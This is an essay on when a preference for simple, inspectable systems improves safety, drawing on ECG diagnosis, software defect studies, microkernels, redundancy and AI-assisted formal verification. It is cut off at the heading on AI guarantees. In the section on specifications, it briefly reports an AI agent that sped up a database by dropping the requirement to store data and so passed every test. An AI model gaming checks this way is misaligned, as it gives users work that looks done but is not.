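# When a preference for simple, legible systems is good safety reasoning

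## What simple, legible and safe mean

Engineers, regulators and AI researchers often prefer simple systems to complicated ones, and systems whose workings people can inspect to those they can only test from outside, because they consider them safer. This preference appears in software design, computer security, medicine and machine learning. It combines several distinct arguments, and "simple", "legible" and "safe" each have more than one meaning.

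Emergency departments offer a fairly clear example of the choice. When a patient arrives with chest pain, doctors record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, or leads. The standard rule for spotting a blocked coronary artery uses the ST segment, the stretch of the tracing that follows the main spike. If this segment is at least 0.1 millivolts above the baseline in two neighbouring leads, the patient needs urgent treatment. Two of the chest leads have higher thresholds, which depend on age and sex. A medical student can learn the rule in minutes, and anyone can use a ruler to check that it was applied correctly. The alternative is Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the company Powerful Medical, which analyses the whole tracing and returns a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 indicates a blocked artery.

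*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) tested both the rule and the network on 24,511 patients at five Swedish emergency departments, 467 of whom had a heart attack from a blocked artery. The rule caught 23% of these heart attacks and the network 52%. The network also raised fewer false alarms. About half of its 480 alarms were right, compared with roughly one in six of the rule's 611. Three authors hold shares in Powerful Medical, although the company ran its software without knowing the diagnoses. Software rather than doctors measured the tracings for the rule, which probably made the rule miss some heart attacks. Neither point seems enough to explain the difference.

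The study's counts also imply that the network missed seven of the 107 patients whom the rule caught. One was a 62-year-old man whose tracing scored 0.49. A doctor can point to the raised segment that triggered the rule in his case, but nobody can explain why the network's score was 0.49 rather than 0.51. Clinicians often cannot tell whether such a network relies on real physiology or on a quirk of its training data, according to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*. Tomala and Kłaczyński (2026), in *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, found no trial showing that AI-guided care of these patients reduces deaths.

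Opaque systems do not always perform better, either, and a single relevant measurement can outperform a large model. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ECG network on two groups of European patients to see how well it detected heart attacks of every kind. It compared the network with a single blood measurement of troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle. Given one patient with a heart attack and one without, the network ranked the patient with the heart attack higher 78% of the time in one group and 84% in the other. The blood test did so 94% and 93% of the time.

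### Kinds of simplicity

"Simple" can mean having few parts, few interactions between them, few adjustable parameters, or a short description. A system can be simple in one of these senses and complicated in another.

A system can be simple because it has few parts or because its parts interact little. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could affect one another, which is 45 pairs for ten parts and 190 for twenty, but designers decide how many of those pairs interact. Twenty parts in a chain have only 19 links, so they can have fewer interactions than ten parts that are densely connected. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, the computer scientist Tony Hoare (1980) argued that nobody could write a wholly reliable program in the programming language PL/I, because the correctness of each part depended on every other part having avoided the language's traps.

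Parameters are the numbers that a designer or a training process can adjust. The ECG rule has about half a dozen, counting its thresholds and the age at which one of them changes. Tomala and Kłaczyński report that the network from which Powerful Medical derived Queen of Hearts has about 210,000.

If simple means having a short description, whether a neural network is simple depends on which part is described. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a GPT, the type of network behind most chatbots. The file contains the whole algorithm, and the rest, in his words, "is just efficiency". Its network has 4,192 parameters, while production models use the same core algorithm with hundreds of billions, as the commentary *microgpt demystifying llms* points out. A large language model is therefore a modest piece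 of software when measured by its training algorithm, but among the most complicated things people have made when measured by its parameters. Reading the 200 lines teaches a programmer how the network learns but almost nothing about what a particular trained network will write. That depends on the text it learned from, so full instructions for reproducing a trained network have to include that text.

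A shorter text is not necessarily safer. In 1963 Hoare passed on a request from customers who wanted to stop declaring every variable before using it. The ALGOL language committee refused because it considered this redundancy the best protection against coding errors. Hoare came to agree, and told an audience that programmers should be delighted to type a program out three times if that would remove every error. Lengthening a written rule can have mixed results. When Lindow and colleagues added extra leads and special criteria for patients with certain heart conditions to the ECG rule, it caught 41% of the blocked arteries instead of 23%, but only 14% of its alarms were correct.

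### Legibility and the inspector

A system is legible if its builders have made it so that a given inspector, with given tools and time, can tell what it does and predict what it will do. The political scientist James Scott used the word for societies that states rearrange so that officials can read them. The definition names an inspector because the term has no fixed meaning without one. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, noted that researchers have no agreed technical definition of "explainable" AI, the term in their field closest to "legible".

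Legibility can change while the system's logic stays the same. Around 1960 Hoare invented Quicksort, a fast sorting method, and found it very difficult to explain to his boss, who bet him sixpence that it would not work as promised. In 1961 he took a course on ALGOL 60, which allows a procedure to call itself, and saw how to write the same steps clearly in that notation.

Adding to a system can make it easier to check. In an early talk that Hoare quoted, Alan Turing compared checking a large program to checking a long addition. If the page shows only the columns of figures and the answer, the checker has to redo the whole sum at one sitting. If it also shows each column's total and the carries, the checker can verify each column separately. Conversely, a small system can be illegible. The 4,192 numbers in Karpathy's little network would fit on a few sheets of paper, but a reader would learn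 nothing from them.

Inspection is also limited by what the inspector knows how to read. Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, trained another network to find blocked arteries and noted that human oversight of its detections is limited, since many blocked arteries leave no sign on the tracing that doctors can recognise. They therefore called for randomised trials before hospitals use such models. Trials judge a model by its outcomes, which is necessary when inspection fails.

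A more legible model can be less accurate even with the same inputs. Patlatzoglou and colleagues compressed ECGs into 51 informative features that a cardiologist can view as changes in the shape of a heartbeat, then estimated patients' ages from them. A linear formula, which shows how much each feature counts, was off by 10.1 years on average, while a small neural network using the same features was off by 8.5.

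Designers build legibility in, so it is scarce in emergent systems, meaning those whose overall order arose through evolution, trade or training without anyone designing the whole. Examples include brains, ecosystems, markets and trained neural networks. People can still study such systems after they have formed, as interpretability research attempts to do for neural networks.

### What counts as safe

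A fault is a defect in a part, and a failure is when the system doesn't do what it should. A system can have faults for years without failing. Its safety depends on how often and how badly it fails, how soon anyone notices, and whether it recovers. A failure is graceful when it is partial, recoverable and slow enough to notice. Failing gracefully is different from failing rarely, since a system may fail gracefully every week or fail completely once in thirty years.

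The ECG case shows why a single error rate is a poor measure. After a false alarm, doctors examine the arteries and find none blocked. A miss can go unnoticed for hours while heart muscle dies. Lindow and colleagues studied patients with blocked arteries who had their arteries examined. Those whose tracing met the rule waited a median of 2.3 hours for the procedure, while those whose tracing did not meet it waited a median of 13 hours. Doctors also considered symptoms and blood tests, so the rule does not explain the whole difference.

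Computer security has a principle based on this asymmetry. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends that a system refuse access unless someone has expressly granted it. If an administrator's mistake in a list of permissions locks out a legitimate user, that user will complain and the mistake will get fixed. A mistake in a list of prohibitions can let in someone who should have been kept out, and that person has no reason to report it.

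Noticing failures promptly may require a more complex system. The ALGOL compiler that Hoare's team built in the early 1960s made programs check that a table entry existed each time they looked one up. Years later the company offered customers the option of switching off the checks to gain speed, but the customers unanimously refused because they knew how often such errors occurred in live use. Without the checks, the compiled programs would have been simpler, but their failures would have been harder to notice.

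### The preference in its holders' words

Hoare gave the best-known statement of this preference. He said that a software designer can keep a program "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or let it become "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies". He was describing his warnings to the ALGOL committee, which in 1965 had passed over a modest draft of the language's next version for an ambitious and obscure one.

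Hoare's joke depends on the word "obviously". He says that nobody can see whether the complicated design has defects. He plainly believed that it has more of them, but he doesn't say so here. His claim is about legibility, and simplicity is the means to it. He also called the simple way "far more difficult", since it requires designers to accept limited objectives.

His evidence was his own career. Shortly before that committee meeting, he had abandoned an operating-software project that had consumed more than thirty man-years. A senior manager told him that he had let his programmers do things he did not himself understand. Hoare then allowed nothing he did not understand, and within a year the company had recovered. But he had also split the staff into small teams, sent their leaders to talk to customers, and refused any feature that would take more than three months, so nobody can tell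 how much his understanding contributed to the recovery.

Saltzer and Schroeder made a more exact argument under the name "economy of mechanism". Their advice was "Keep the design as simple and small as possible" (original page reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). Their reason is specific to security. A mistake that opens an improper route into a system will not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper routes. Someone has to find it by reading the software line by line, and people can do that only if the design is small. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, summarizes the principle as making a design easier to test and validate. That summary leaves out part of the argument, which is that ordinary use reveals little about this kind of defect.

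Luke Muehlhauser set out the corresponding view for AI in 2013, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* presents it as a common view, not a consensus. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and seeing inside gives people further ways to verify it, including mathematical proof. But the most useful AI methods tend to be the least transparent. Systems of explicit logical rules, for example, are easier to inspect than statistical ones but less widely used. People who hold this view suggest investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in tools for seeing into opaque ones.

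Muehlhauser opened a forum thread under the same title, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, to collect objections. One commenter defended inspection using Hoare's Quicksort as an example. The algorithm would run fast on every one of a thousand large random lists, but an attacker who reads the code can construct a list that makes the running time grow with the square of the list's length. Another replied that any serious tester would try such lists. A third wondered whether transparency had become a goal in itself, when the goal was safety and transparency stops helping once a system is complex enough.

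Muehlhauser had raised that last worry himself, as the first of three open questions. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them) with 200 nodes. That advantage is much less clear with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, and an inspector can at least query the network for the probability of a given statement. A system can also be a black box in practice even if every detail is visible. Muehlhauser's example was a computer emulation of a human brain, where people could search every stored bit but would understand hardly any of it.

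He also asked whether the usual categories of method predict transparency, given that logical rules and Bayesian networks can express the same probabilistic model. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. He also asked how much transparency depends on the system and how much on the tools for inspecting it. A poor display can mislead people even when the information they need is available. He cited Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that an American warship shot down partly because of an unclear interface. Better tools could therefore make a system more legible without simplifying it.

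The case for simple, legible systems therefore depends on particular mechanisms, each of which may hold without the others. Fewer parts may leave fewer places for faults. A small design may be easier to prove correct formally, and a small safeguard may limit the harm from a complicated component. Loose connections between parts may keep a fault from spreading, and a model with few parameters may avoid fitting noise in its data. People may catch errors in a system they can read. However, simplification may also remove the redundancy, variety or local knowledge that kept the system working.

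## How size and duplication affect the number of failures

The first reason to have few parts is that a system that needs all of its parts to work becomes less reliable as their number grows. If the parts fail independently and each works with probability *r*, a system of *n* parts works with probability *rⁿ*. When *r* is 0.9999, that probability is about 0.951 for 500 parts, 0.905 for 1,000 and 0.37 for 10,000, so the 1,000-part system fails nearly one time in ten. For that system to work 99% of the time, each part could fail only once in 100,000 uses.

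Software does not fit this formula neatly. A bearing wears out at an unpredictable moment, but a fault in a program is there from the day someone writes it and can cause a failure each time an input reaches it. Extra code matters mostly because it gives programmers more places to make mistakes. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites published estimates of 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines of code. Even at the low end, the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, would have about 13,000 faults in its 26 million lines.

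### Complexity and defects

An average per thousand lines doesn't show how much the code branches. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed measuring this with cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. To compute it, one draws the program as a diagram with *n* nodes for its blocks of instructions and *e* arrows for the possible steps from one block to another. The complexity is *e* − *n* + 2*p*, where *p* is the number of separate diagrams, usually one. A straight sequence has two nodes and one arrow, which gives 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. A single if-then-else has four nodes and four arrows, which gives 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For ordinary programs the result is one plus the number of decisions. McCabe wanted programmers to limit this number instead of limiting only the length of their programs.

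Longer programs contain more decisions, though, so a link between complexity and faults may reflect only length. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested this on 174 classes (self-contained units of a program) from a telecommunications framework written in C++. Failures in real use had revealed 192 faults in 70 of the classes. One measure adds up the cyclomatic complexity of all the routines in a class. When this sum rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the class had a fault rose by a factor of 1.74. Once the analysis also included the number of lines, the factor fell to 0.80, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The factor for length itself was 2.4. None of the study's other measures predicted faults after this correction either.

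They used invented data on 220 classes to show how class size can make links between classes look dangerous. Of the 110 classes with many links to other classes, 91 are faulty, compared with 19 of the 110 with few links. But among long classes, 91% are faulty whether they have many links or few, and among short classes, 9% are. The overall difference arises because long classes tend to have both more links and more faults.

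Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to the journal version by El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001). A confounding variable has to come before the thing it confounds, and programmers can measure many features of a design before they know how long the code will be. A convoluted design may be why a class is long, in which case correcting for length removes part of the design's harm from the estimate. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, repeated the analysis on 23 systems with stronger statistical methods. Size explained the link with faults in most systems for only one of seven design measures, the number of other classes that a class is coupled to. For the other six, the result depended on the system.

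Larger studies have not settled the matter. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Debate*, analysed about 730,000 routines from 47 Java projects and found that McCabe's number improved on predictions from length alone. But they were predicting how much programmers would later change a routine, not whether it had faults. Friesen, Morton-Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *The Repeat Offenders*, tracked faults in almost 700,000 Java routines over the routines' first five years. Under their broadest definition of a bug fix, about 7% of routines needed more than one fix, and in half the projects these routines accounted for at least three-quarters of all bugs. They tended to be longer and more complex from the start. Yet prediction models given 14 measurements of each new routine, including its length and McCabe's number, were poor at identifying which ones would need repeated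 fixes, partly because such routines are rare.

The most recent evidence comes from applications built around large language models. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 118 components of such applications for three signs of trouble: repeated bug fixes, the number of months in which someone had to change the component, and the number of people who changed it. McCabe's number had an average correlation of 0.39 with these signs, which fell to 0.06 after correction for length. For repeated bug fixes alone, the corrected correlation was 0.19, just large enough to be statistically significant. Counts of the distinct things that a component manages did better. After the same correction, the number of places where it stores memory had a correlation of 0.40, and the number of places where it calls a language model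 had one of 0.38. Only ten of the 52 measures tested survived the correction, but these two also held up on 20 further components. Components whose prompts contained more explicit constraints needed slightly less maintenance, so some additions to a program may protect it, as Hoare concluded about variable declarations.

Length is therefore the most dependable warning sign of faults, and the number of branches adds little to it. The number of separate things a program has to keep track of may add more. These are only correlations, and a hard task can produce both long code and faulty code. The studies do not show that splitting one tangled routine into ten short ones removes any faults, and splitting it creates new connections between routines. They fit better with Hoare's advice to accept limited objectives, since leaving out a feature avoids the faults its code might have contained.

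### Containing faults and ruling them out

Designers can also limit the damage a fault can do. In Linux, device drivers and file systems run inside the kernel with full control of the machine, so all 26 million lines belong to the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the system's security claims to hold. A microkernel gives this control only to the most basic functions and runs everything else as separate programs with limited permissions. The seL4 microkernel has about 9,000 lines, and its developers have proved its code correct.

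Biggs and colleagues estimated how much difference this would make. They examined how each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical in a public database as of late 2017 could affect a security-critical application on a hypothetical system with all of Linux's functions but seL4 as its kernel. Two of the three researchers judged every case separately, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three cases that lacked enough information, leaving 112.

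| Effect on the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, even with an unproved microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, but only if the kernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Loss of one service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Attackers can read or alter some data, but cannot take over the system | 43 | 38% |
| Same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was a mistake in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux it could let an attacker run code with the kernel's privileges, but on a microkernel the attacker would control little more than the driver. A flaw in a touchscreen driver was critical on either design, because that driver could access the chip that held the phone's startup software, which runs before any kernel.

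These figures probably overstate the benefit. Heiser helped to create seL4, and the system in the comparison did not exist. The study also assumed an application that takes precautions against its own operating system, for instance by encrypting its files, and it left out any new faults the replacement would have introduced. Still, the result for unproved microkernels follows fairly directly from where the faulty code runs. But a small kernel does not guarantee security, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, acknowledged that several commercial microkernel systems have had critical vulnerabilities.

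The imaginary system would have a smaller trusted base, but it would not be simpler overall. It would still need the drivers and file systems, and a request to one of them would take four switches between privilege levels instead of two.

Google has been writing Android code in a newer language, Rust, without shrinking the system. Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory outside the space meant for them, and attackers exploit these memory-safety errors. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could make them. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) estimated that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, and its Rust code 0.2. The Rust figure is based on a single bug in about five million lines, which Google caught before release. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its faults. But even if it contains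 a hundred more such bugs, the density would be about 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). The improvement came from using Rust, which prevents this class of error but requires programmers to follow more rules. Shorter programs do not explain it, because a line of Rust does about as much as a line of C++. Other kinds of error made up more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025.

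The one Rust bug would not have been exploitable on phones with Android's default memory allocator, the component that assigns memory to programs. This allocator places inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of a block crashes instead of silently corrupting adjacent memory.

### Duplication and shared causes

Duplicating a part makes a system safer by adding to it, as those forbidden zones did. Suppose a part fails once in 1,000 uses and either of two copies can do the job. If the copies fail independently, both fail together once in a million uses. Each further copy multiplies the probability that they all fail by 0.001, so adding parts here makes the system fail less often.

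But copies often share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design, and a problem with any of these can make several supposedly independent parts fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. If each copy fails with probability *p* and a fraction *b* of its failures have a shared cause, both copies fail with probability *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)². With *p* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as it would if the copies failed independently. A third copy hardly helps, because the shared causes disable it too. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, lowering the rate of joint failures to about one in 90,000 uses.

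Identical copies of a program have a shared fraction close to one, because they contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts this with hardware, where parts wear out at different times. In N-version programming, a remedy proposed in 1978, several teams each write their own program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the answers. If three versions fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, two or more fail together about three times in a million uses.

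In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

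Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, arguing among other things that a stricter development process would have prevented many of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work, which had examined only whether the versions failed independently. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that several programmers had sometimes made the same logical mistake at a difficult point in the problem. In other cases, different mistakes made programs fail on the same unusual inputs. They concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would probably do little to reduce these shared failures.

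The experiment shows that engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of separate programs together and trust the result. It used one task and one group of students, so it cannot establish how much overlap to expect elsewhere. A majority vote can still correct any fault that most versions do not share. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that measuring the overlap directly is not feasible for the most critical systems. If a system is supposed to fail once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run it for about 114,000 years to expect a single failure.

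Cost used to limit N-version programming to a few safety-critical systems, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) described people generating many versions from one specification. The benefit will still depend on how many errors the versions share.

Leaving out duplication can be the more dangerous choice, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. This was simpler, because the software did not need to compare the sensors or have a rule for what to do when they disagreed.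 On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The single sensor was one of several causes. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that crews would recognise the problem and react within seconds. But comparing the two sensors would have exposed the false readings. Boeing's revised MCAS makes this comparison and does not act if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

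The drawback of the second sensor is that a fault in either one can now disable MCAS. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 uses, that happens about once in 500. But MCAS now acts on false readings only if both sensors are wrong in a similar way, which would happen less than once in a million uses if they failed independently. Pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so this is a good trade-off. However, the two sensors are of the same type and fly through the same ice, so a single cause could make both fail. Europe's aviation regulator asked Boeing to add a third value, which the aircraft calculates from other instruments.

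## What formal proof guarantees, and for how large a system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input a program could receive. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and duplication and cross-checks only limit the harm that faults do, so none of these methods can show that a program has no faults. To verify a program, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. They then describe the program as a mathematical model and prove that everything the model can do meets the specification. A proof assistant, a program for checking proofs, checks every step. The result also depends on assumptions about whatever the model leaves out, such as the hardware.

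Take a counter *c* that starts at 0 and has two operations. Reset sets *c* to 0. Increment adds 1 if *c* is less than 10 and otherwise does nothing. The specification is that *c* is always a whole number from 0 to 10. A tester could try a million sequences of operations and leave infinitely many untried, but the proof is short:

1. At the start *c* is 0, which is in the range.
2. After a reset *c* is 0, which is in the range.
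3. If *c* is in the range before an increment, either it is at most 9, so that *c* + 1 is at most 10, or it is 10 and stays there.

No sequence of operations can therefore take *c* out of the range. Engineers call a property that every operation preserves an invariant.

The counter can still fail. If Increment never did anything, the counter would meet this specification, which doesn't require it to count. In the model, each operation also finishes before the next begins. On a machine with two processors, both could check *c* while it is 9, find it less than 10, and then each add 1, which leaves 11. The machine runs compiled code, so a compiler that turned "less than 10" into "at most 10" would also let the counter reach 11.

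### The seL4 proof

The first verified kernel, Kit, had about 300 lines of machine language, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). The seL4 microkernel that Heiser and his colleagues described in 2009 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Their proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, and left out the 1,200 that start the kernel up.

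The specification describes in abstract terms what each request to the kernel should do. The team wrote a working prototype and automatically translated it into a more detailed description, which sits between the specification and the C code. They proved that the C code does only what the detailed description allows, and that the detailed description allows only what the specification allows, so the C code does only what the specification allows. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever requests other programs send it.

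Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and a move to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed 144 more. Most were mistakes such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

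The team later proved that the kernel, if set up correctly, stops one program from altering another's data without permission. For some processors they also proved that the compiled code matches the C, which removes the need to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users still have to trust the hardware, the start-up code, about 340 lines of assembly on one family of processors, and any device that can write to memory directly. The proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

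The seL4 project reports that nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification since 2009. Unproved versions of the kernel have had defects, including the multiprocessor version, where the counter also went wrong. Every kind of code that the proof assumes is correct has had defects too. These are the developers' own records, but outsiders have also attacked the system. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a test on an unmanned helicopter that ran Linux on top of seL4. The attackers started with full control of Linux but could not affect the rest of the system. The same attackers had broken into the earlier versions of the test vehicles.

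### Where the bugs in verified systems lie

Compilers allow a better comparison because most of them have no proof. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program. Researchers generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers, and looked for results that differed. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs and found some in every compiler they tried. Comparing results worked because unrelated compilers did not seem to make the same mistakes, unlike the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

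CompCert had bugs as well. It compiled one very short function to return 0 instead of 1. That bug and five like it were in the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two others came from CompCert's description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. Csmith found no bugs in the proved stages after six years of processor time testing CompCert, though it found bugs in the corresponding stages of every other compiler tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the unproved part.

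Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. The programs have to keep the copies consistent even though messages get lost and machines crash, and the rules for doing this, the protocols, are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers found 16 bugs:

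| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program if a signal interrupted it |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required that a request take effect exactly once |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, which even mature systems without proofs often have. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result matches those for CompCert and seL4, where the proofs also held and the bugs were in parts the proofs assumed were correct. The faulty connecting layers, specifications and tools usually had only a few hundred lines, so engineers know where to test, and the researchers wrote tests that detect 13 of the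 16 bugs.

### Why proofs have needed small systems

The seL4 team designed the kernel so that they could prove it correct. It ran on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, so that one operation would rarely interrupt another. The team also moved decisions about allocating memory out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. Heiser and his colleagues acknowledged that users must still trust those programs, but engineers can verify them separately.

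Interactions between parts of the kernel added more work to the proof than the length of the code did. When the team added a system call that combined a few existing ones, they wrote it in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week. Adding interrupts, address spaces and a new way of organising memory took several months of work to design and write, and another one and a half to two person-years to prove. These features introduced new invariants, and the team had to show that every operation in the kernel, old and new, preserved them.

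If every operation must be checked against every invariant, ten of each make 100 combinations and twenty of each make 400. If both numbers rise in proportion to the size of a system, doubling the system quadruples the work. Klein and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the seL4 proofs, where proof length rose with the square of the number of concepts in the statement being proved. Effort rose in proportion to proof length. They treat the rule as tentative, and a wider study found it in only about 50 of some 200 published proofs, though most clearly in those about software. If the rule applied to whole systems, one ten times the size of seL4 would need a hundred times the effort, or about 2,000 person-years. Even seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. Proof has therefore mostly been used for small, critical components.

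### Proofs written by AI

AI has removed much of this labor. The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite systems of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions with tools, to rewrite the proof for the proof assistant Lean. They finished in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines, more than 200 times the length of the original seL4 proof, though line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable and AI may write longer proofs than it needs to. The work also exposed many small slips in the published record and 34 noteworthy problems, which the team had to resolve.

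Nobody will read 43 million lines, but nobody needs to, because Lean checks every step with a kernel of a few thousand lines. People can audit that kernel, and several groups have rewritten it independently. To know what the agents proved, a reader needs only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. The proof itself can be long and illegible, provided that the checker and the statement are short and legible.

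*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, describes an early example in software. Anthropic's model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. It then proved that compressing any data below one gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that another copy of Claude attacked the program without being told about the proof. After 105 million trial runs, it had found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs, again outside the proof: a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a crash caused by a false file size in the part that reads archives, for which nobody had proved anything.

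By October, Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the method turned each test into a specification, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

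Unlike the seL4 kernel, these libraries were not designed to be easy to verify. Claude also worked on the compiled code, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct. The security firm Zellic went further in one respect (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Its proof covers everything that one Linux program does from start to finish, on the type of processor found in most PCs. A program no longer has to be simple to be proved correct, as it did in 2009, although nobody has yet proved a system the size of Linux correct.

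### The specification remains

Verifying the 123 libraries was feasible partly because the requirement was nearly the same for all of them. Every program should avoid corrupting its memory. A proof of memory safety does not show that a library that reads documents reads them correctly. To prove that, someone has to define "correctly" for that library.

The zlib theorem has the same kind of gap as the counter's specification. A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy the theorem, which does not require files to get smaller. The Lean version does compress files, but the evidence for that is an ordinary test suite. Lorica (2026) recalls a worse case in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, in which an AI agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed every test, and it would also have met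 a formal specification based on the same incomplete list of requirements.

Specifications also grow with the code. Klein and colleagues found that the specification of each seL4 function lengthened in proportion to its code, so a very large program may need a specification too long for anyone to understand. They recommend proving shorter statements about the specification itself, for example that no program can change data without permission. De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. Both methods make the specification more legible and work best where people already agree on what they want the program to do.

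AI can also write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that studied three existing programs, decided what to prove about them, and produced more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. The agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But an agent that infers the requirements from the code may copy the programmer's misunderstanding into the specification, and the proof will then succeed despite the error. Someone who knows what the software is for therefore still has to read the theorems.

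### Guarantees for AI systems

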